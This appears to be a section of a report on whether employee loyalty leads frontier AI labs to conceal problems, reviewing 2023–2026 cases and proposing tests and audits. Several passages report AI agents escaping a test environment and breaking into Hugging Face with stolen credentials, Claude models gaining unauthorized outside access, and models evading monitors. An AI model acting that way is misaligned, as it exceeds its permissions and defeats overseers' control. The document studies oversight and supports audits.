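A lab could also write a few narrow exceptions into its rules in advance, such as one for leaving the details of a biological hazard out of its public reports. It could let someone outside the lab decide whether a case qualifies, preferably someone with no financial stake in the lab's success.

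## What the record of frontier AI labs shows

No published study seems to have measured organizational identification or unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB) among the staff of a frontier AI lab, and no representative survey of lab employees on these subjects is widely known. The closest substitutes are petitions, open letters and interviews with journalists, but their participants are self-selected. The public record can therefore show only whether the labs have conditions associated with UPB in other organizations, and how some of their staff have acted.

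Several of the conditions are present at frontier AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely, and competition seemed to strengthen the link between identification and unethical pro-organizational behavior in Chen and colleagues' research. According to Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, many labs began as idealistic research groups, and the most sought-after researchers now receive pay packages worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Employees who believe in reciprocity might well feel indebted to such an employer. Some also describe a strong attachment. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter they wrote after OpenAI fired them in 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say of the company that "its mission has been central to our lives."

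However, being devoted to a mission is not quite the same as identifying with a company. A researcher who cares above all about making AI safe may see her employer as a means to that end and turn against it if she decides it isn't helping.

None of this shows that anyone at a lab did wrong out of loyalty. The same conduct usually has at least four other possible explanations, which make different predictions.

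| Explanation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Identification | The most attached employees protect the company even when they gain nothing, but object if they think it is damaging itself. |
| Equity | People's conduct depends on what they own. They are most protective before they can sell their shares. |
| Competition | People take shortcuts when a rival is close, however attached they are to the company. |
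| Legal duties of secrecy | People withhold the same kinds of information whether it flatters or embarrasses the company, and talk once the company releases them. |
| Honest disagreement | People give reasons that they would also accept from a rival, and keep their view when it costs them something. |

More than one can be true of the same person.

### The staff letter of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Microsoft had offered every employee a job. Altman returned in less than a week, with a mostly new board.

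Signing wasn't UPB, because the employees deceived nobody. It does look like loyalty overriding a concern about candor, since more than nine in ten employees sided with Altman before they knew the details of the accusation against him. They also threatened to leave OpenAI, which suggests they were more attached to Altman, their colleagues or the work than to the organization. Many posted the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people," which Korbak and colleagues repeat at the end of their 2026 letter.

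Money is a strong rival explanation for the employees' threat to quit. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many employees may also have believed that the board had acted badly, because it gave them almost no reasons for the dismissal. A law firm that OpenAI hired concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal. Secrecy explains little of the employees' behavior, and Microsoft's offer of jobs made their threat easy to carry out.

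Nearly everyone signed, which leaves hardly any variation for testing whether the main reason was equity or identification. Employees with little to sell should have been slower to sign if it was equity, and the most attached should have signed first if it was identification. Some people probably signed because their colleagues had.

### The 2024 exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or mention the promise. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from the terms. That summer, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its exit agreements had also barred criticism, and said it wouldn't enforce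 them against people who raised safety concerns.

A former employee's silence under such an agreement is very weak evidence of loyalty, because someone who despised the company would have had the same reason to keep quiet as someone who loved it. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign even though he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth, and few people would do that.

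If people stayed quiet because of the agreements, some should have spoken once OpenAI released them from those terms. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies not to punish staff who warned about risks. Six of them stayed anonymous, evidently because they were still afraid. Most former employees still said little in public, perhaps because they had nothing to report or still owned shares.

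Whoever wrote the terms kept unwelcome information from the public for the company's benefit, which comes close to unethical pro-organizational behavior. But companies often use such clauses, and a lawyer can copy one from a template without feeling any attachment to the client.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed executives months earlier, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no extra security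 measures followed.

This is the clearest reported case of a lab putting speed ahead of a safety concern, and the executives gave the release schedule as their reason. Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of an AI security company, thought that OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a lab more focused on beating competitors than on protecting its own systems, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes, which suggests a shared cause, such as competition or the difficulty of containing these models.

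Executives could also have hurried because they believed OpenAI's lead served humanity, as in the mission argument, or because they thought the monitoring was good enough. If competition was the reason, they would have allowed more time when no rival was about to release a model, whereas executives who trusted the monitoring would have made the same decision without a deadline. Internal schedules and emails could help distinguish these explanations, but outsiders have seen only a few messages.

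According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), twenty members of Congress complained in October that OpenAI had left the two employees' warnings out of its August 31 reply to an earlier letter about the breach. If the person who drafted the reply knew about the warnings and left them out to protect OpenAI, that was UPB by omission. But the drafter may not have known, or may have followed a lawyer's advice to volunteer nothing. Legal caution would make a company's replies terse even on subjects that make it look good.

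OpenAI published a technical report on the breach. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes the report as showing that the company had missed several earlier signs of its models exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Publishing those findings is hard to reconcile with a determined cover-up. But OpenAI had already brought in an outside investigator, and a sensible company might also publish such findings if it expected the investigator to publish much the same thing.

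### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The investigator was METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Tomek Korbak was its technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. OpenAI had fired both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, a program manager on its safety team, by October 1, 2026, when CBS News published *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. OpenAI publicly defended the firings on October 9, and some later accounts give the impression that they happened that day.

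OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't give details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research.

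The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They each describe a different reason for their dismissal:

- Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied, "Talking to METR was my job."
- Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She says that she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.
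- Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. The letter says that Balesni consulted managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material with people at other companies.

The letter from Korbak and colleagues reads like loyal dissent. They addressed it to OpenAI's own safety oversight bodies, described themselves as immensely proud to have been part of the team, and urged their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission. The normative conflict model predicts this kind of objection from strongly identified members who think their group is going wrong. But Korbak and colleagues wrote the letter after losing their jobs, when they had good reason to stress their loyalty. A measure of their identification from before the dispute would be better evidence.

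Loyalty could also have shaped the decision to fire them. A manager who identifies strongly with the company may see a private chat with an outside critic as a betrayal, where a less attached manager would see a minor breach of the rules. But the company also had ordinary reasons to worry about leaks. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the company suspected that someone had passed model designs to an outsider, and the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A company with no attachment to its mission would also fire people it believed had leaked its designs.

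The researchers say OpenAI was writing its policies on outside investigators during the investigation, so they and the company may also sincerely disagree about what the rules allowed.

Later events could help distinguish these explanations. If OpenAI was only enforcing its secrecy rules, it is likely to punish flattering leaks in the same way and give METR as much access as before. If it was protecting itself from criticism, it is likely to treat flattering leaks more leniently, and outside evaluators will probably find it harder to get information. The members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and the answer could also help show which explanation is right.

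The firings also make silence at OpenAI harder to interpret. Wang warned that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be fired next. Employees who now keep quiet may be doing so out of fear, however they feel about the company.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. The report also listed its own weak points, such as the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

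Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable of catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read an internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

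The missing examples matter most for candor, because without them readers of the public version had a more favorable picture than METR did. Anthropic may have left them out to avoid embarrassment. It may also have had a good security reason, since an example of how a model evaded a monitor could help an attacker or another model do the same. Someone with both versions could compare these explanations by counting the examples withheld. Anthropic would have withheld mostly failures if it wanted to avoid embarrassment, but for security it would also have withheld examples of successful monitoring that revealed how the monitoring worked.

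Anthropic showed METR the unflattering examples and let it publish its assessment of them. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This is evidence against deliberate concealment, at least from METR. However, Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the internal report alone, so they couldn't check whether Anthropic had also left something out of that report.

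METR had far more access for a second review, which covered the use of AI to automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Honest disagreement about a vague threshold could lead people to different conclusions, but so could reluctance to find that their company had crossed it.

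One close call can't distinguish bias from chance error, but a series could. Suppose an auditor collects ten close calls that a company got wrong, and an unbiased company would have been equally likely to err in either direction on each. Without bias, the chance that all ten errors would favor the company is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. Such a result still wouldn't tell the auditor why the company's judgment was skewed, because identification, equity and competition could all produce that bias.

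A letter that Anthropic sent to Congress raises a similar question. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic described this in the letter as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration," rather than evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The misconfiguration was real. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected them to the open internet. Blaming the setup also made the company's models look better, however, and loyal employees might find that explanation easier to believe. The correction is consistent with an honest mistake, although a company might also correct a misleading statement because people had noticed it.

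### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives." Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon criticized the companies' safety work as inadequate to the pressure but did not dismiss it as fake. Coxon also complained that researchers who see the danger carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

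Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. If he was right, this would be an example of advantageous comparison, one of Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement. But this is one person's impression, and fear of a reckless rival can be reasonable.

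Coxon had a financial reason to stay at Anthropic longer. He left after four months and would have received his first shares after six, so he gave up a large sum. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which might gain if Anthropic lost customers, but he had criticized OpenAI just as harshly. Honest disagreement explains his conduct better than money does.

His resignation is much weaker evidence about his identification with the company, which nobody measured. After four months there, he may never have identified with it strongly, and Packer's model predicts that weakly identified members who see harm will withdraw. Or he may have been deeply attached and found it painful to leave.

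The colleagues who supported Coxon are more informative because they stayed. The day after the announcement, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two current employees, including Hubinger, publicly agreed with Coxon.

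Hubinger told the public something unwelcome about the part of the company he led, two months before Anthropic sold shares to investors. An overidentified employee would probably have defended the company or kept quiet. His statement was only a partial break with Anthropic, which itself warns that AI could be catastrophic, and agreeing with an employer's own warning is fairly safe. Admitting that the company had no plan went further. But he didn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing, so the episode doesn't show what he would do if he found a colleague had hidden a failed safety test.

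### Dissent among other staff

Many other employees have challenged their companies. More than 1,000 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, including 394 at OpenAI, according to Korbak and colleagues. Curi reports that OpenAI researchers and other employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with lawmakers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the pace of the company's own technology drove its positions.

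Some signatures did not express dissent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also written about pacing the frontier, and an employee risks little by signing a petition on a theme the chief executive supports.

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (2026). They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us."

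These accounts are good evidence that dissent exists, but not of how common it is. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, according to Nolan, so even if 25 of the sources had worked there, they would have been about half a percent of its staff. Worried people also have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones.

Equity can discourage employees from speaking out or make it easier for them to do so. An employee whose shares would lose value in a scandal has a reason to keep quiet, especially before a stock market listing. But a scientist who is already rich, and whom rivals want to hire, risks little by challenging management. Curi attributes much of the researchers' influence to this leverage. So the fact that senior researchers speak out doesn't show that a junior employee with a mortgage and unvested shares would feel equally free to.

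Identification could explain the dissent if employees think their company is betraying what it stands for. A simpler explanation is that they believe AI could kill them and would object to dangerous work at any company. Researchers could test the two explanations by asking staff to judge the same risky release by their own company and by a rival. Employees protecting their company's character should object more to their own company's release, while those who mainly fear AI should object to both about equally.

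### Anthropic's change to its pause commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models, used to commit the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version without that unilateral commitment.

Anthropic announced the change, and anyone could compare the two versions, so it wasn't concealment. It could still count as unethical pro-organizational behavior if breaking the earlier promise violated a standard of proper conduct, and people disagree about whether it did.

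The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Calvin also complained that the company had written a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. The argument against the change is that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would set the company back. If the company can drop the promise as that moment approaches, the promise gives little assurance to the regulators and employees who rely on it.

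Anthropic's case was partly about competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors raced ahead. In a long reply to Calvin in October, Amodei defended the new policy as giving the company flexibility it needed, and agreed that some of the other items on the list, including the letter to Congress, could have been handled better. His broader defense relied on the mission argument.

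Amodei also listed actions that had helped safety but hurt the company, such as supporting California's AI safety law, blocking dangerous biological uses of its models and delaying a model called Mythos. He thought that these far outweighed Calvin's list. Past sacrifices are relevant evidence about a company's motives, but they can't show whether a particular later decision was right. Using them to justify that decision would come close to moral licensing. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, accepts that the company has made sacrifices, but thinks that other considerations forced several of them.

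Kaplan gave competition as a reason, so identifying it as a motive takes little inference. It is harder to tell whether he was right that pausing alone would achieve nothing. If Anthropic believed this, it should be willing to pause when its rivals agree to, and should accept the same argument from OpenAI. If it mainly wanted to avoid a burdensome obligation, it can be expected to raise new objections when a joint pause becomes possible. If equity was a motive, the change should have come before a large sale of shares. Anthropic did go public nine months later, but a fast-growing company is nearly always raising money, so the timing is weak evidence.

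Researchers could test whether identification affects how employees judge the change by giving them a description of the two versions and randomly attributing it to Anthropic or to a rival. If strongly identified employees rated the policy much more favorably when it was attributed to their own company, loyalty would be affecting their judgment, but if the name made no difference, they would be judging the argument.

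### Outside checks

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell those who use it how their reports are being handled. In the European Union, whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

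SB 53's protection has gaps that matter for the cases above. It covers staff responsible for safety risks, so a researcher like Coxon, who trained models, might not qualify. It also doesn't list journalists or private evaluators such as METR among those employees can report to. An employee who thinks METR has received a misleading answer would be safer going to the attorney general than correcting the answer herself.

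The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This comes close to a legal duty of candor. To enforce it, the state would need to know what people at the company believed when they made the statement, and often only a whistleblower can tell it that.

Outside audits are also expanding, though most of the expansion is still only promised. Korbak and colleagues cite Altman's public commitment on September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has announced new terms for its own evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under a voluntary accord with the White House.

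How much auditors find will depend on the terms they work under. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. Readers of the November review can therefore be fairly sure that Anthropic did not quietly remove something important. Readers of the October review have that assurance only because METR said that nothing was cut.

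Preparing for an outside audit can reveal problems that an internal search missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude got into outside systems, and reported three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found a fourth case while assembling transcripts to share with METR, in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The omission was probably accidental, since Anthropic disclosed the fourth case itself, but staff might not have looked again if no outside group had been waiting for the transcripts.

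Auditors with access like an employee's could compare what staff wrote to one another with what the company told regulators and the public. At OpenAI, they could find out who knew about the two employees' warnings when the company answered Congress. They could also check claims that outsiders now have to take on trust. OpenAI said in October that when it replayed the Hugging Face breach, its new monitors raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. An auditor could repeat the test and count how often the monitors raise false alarms, because staff soon ignore monitors that raise too many.

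Like the Volkswagen court documents, such comparisons would provide much better evidence of concealment than of the motive for it. Confidential interviews and an anonymous staff survey with a standard identification scale would help identify the motive, particularly if the auditor could compare departments where people had withheld bad news with departments where they had reported it.
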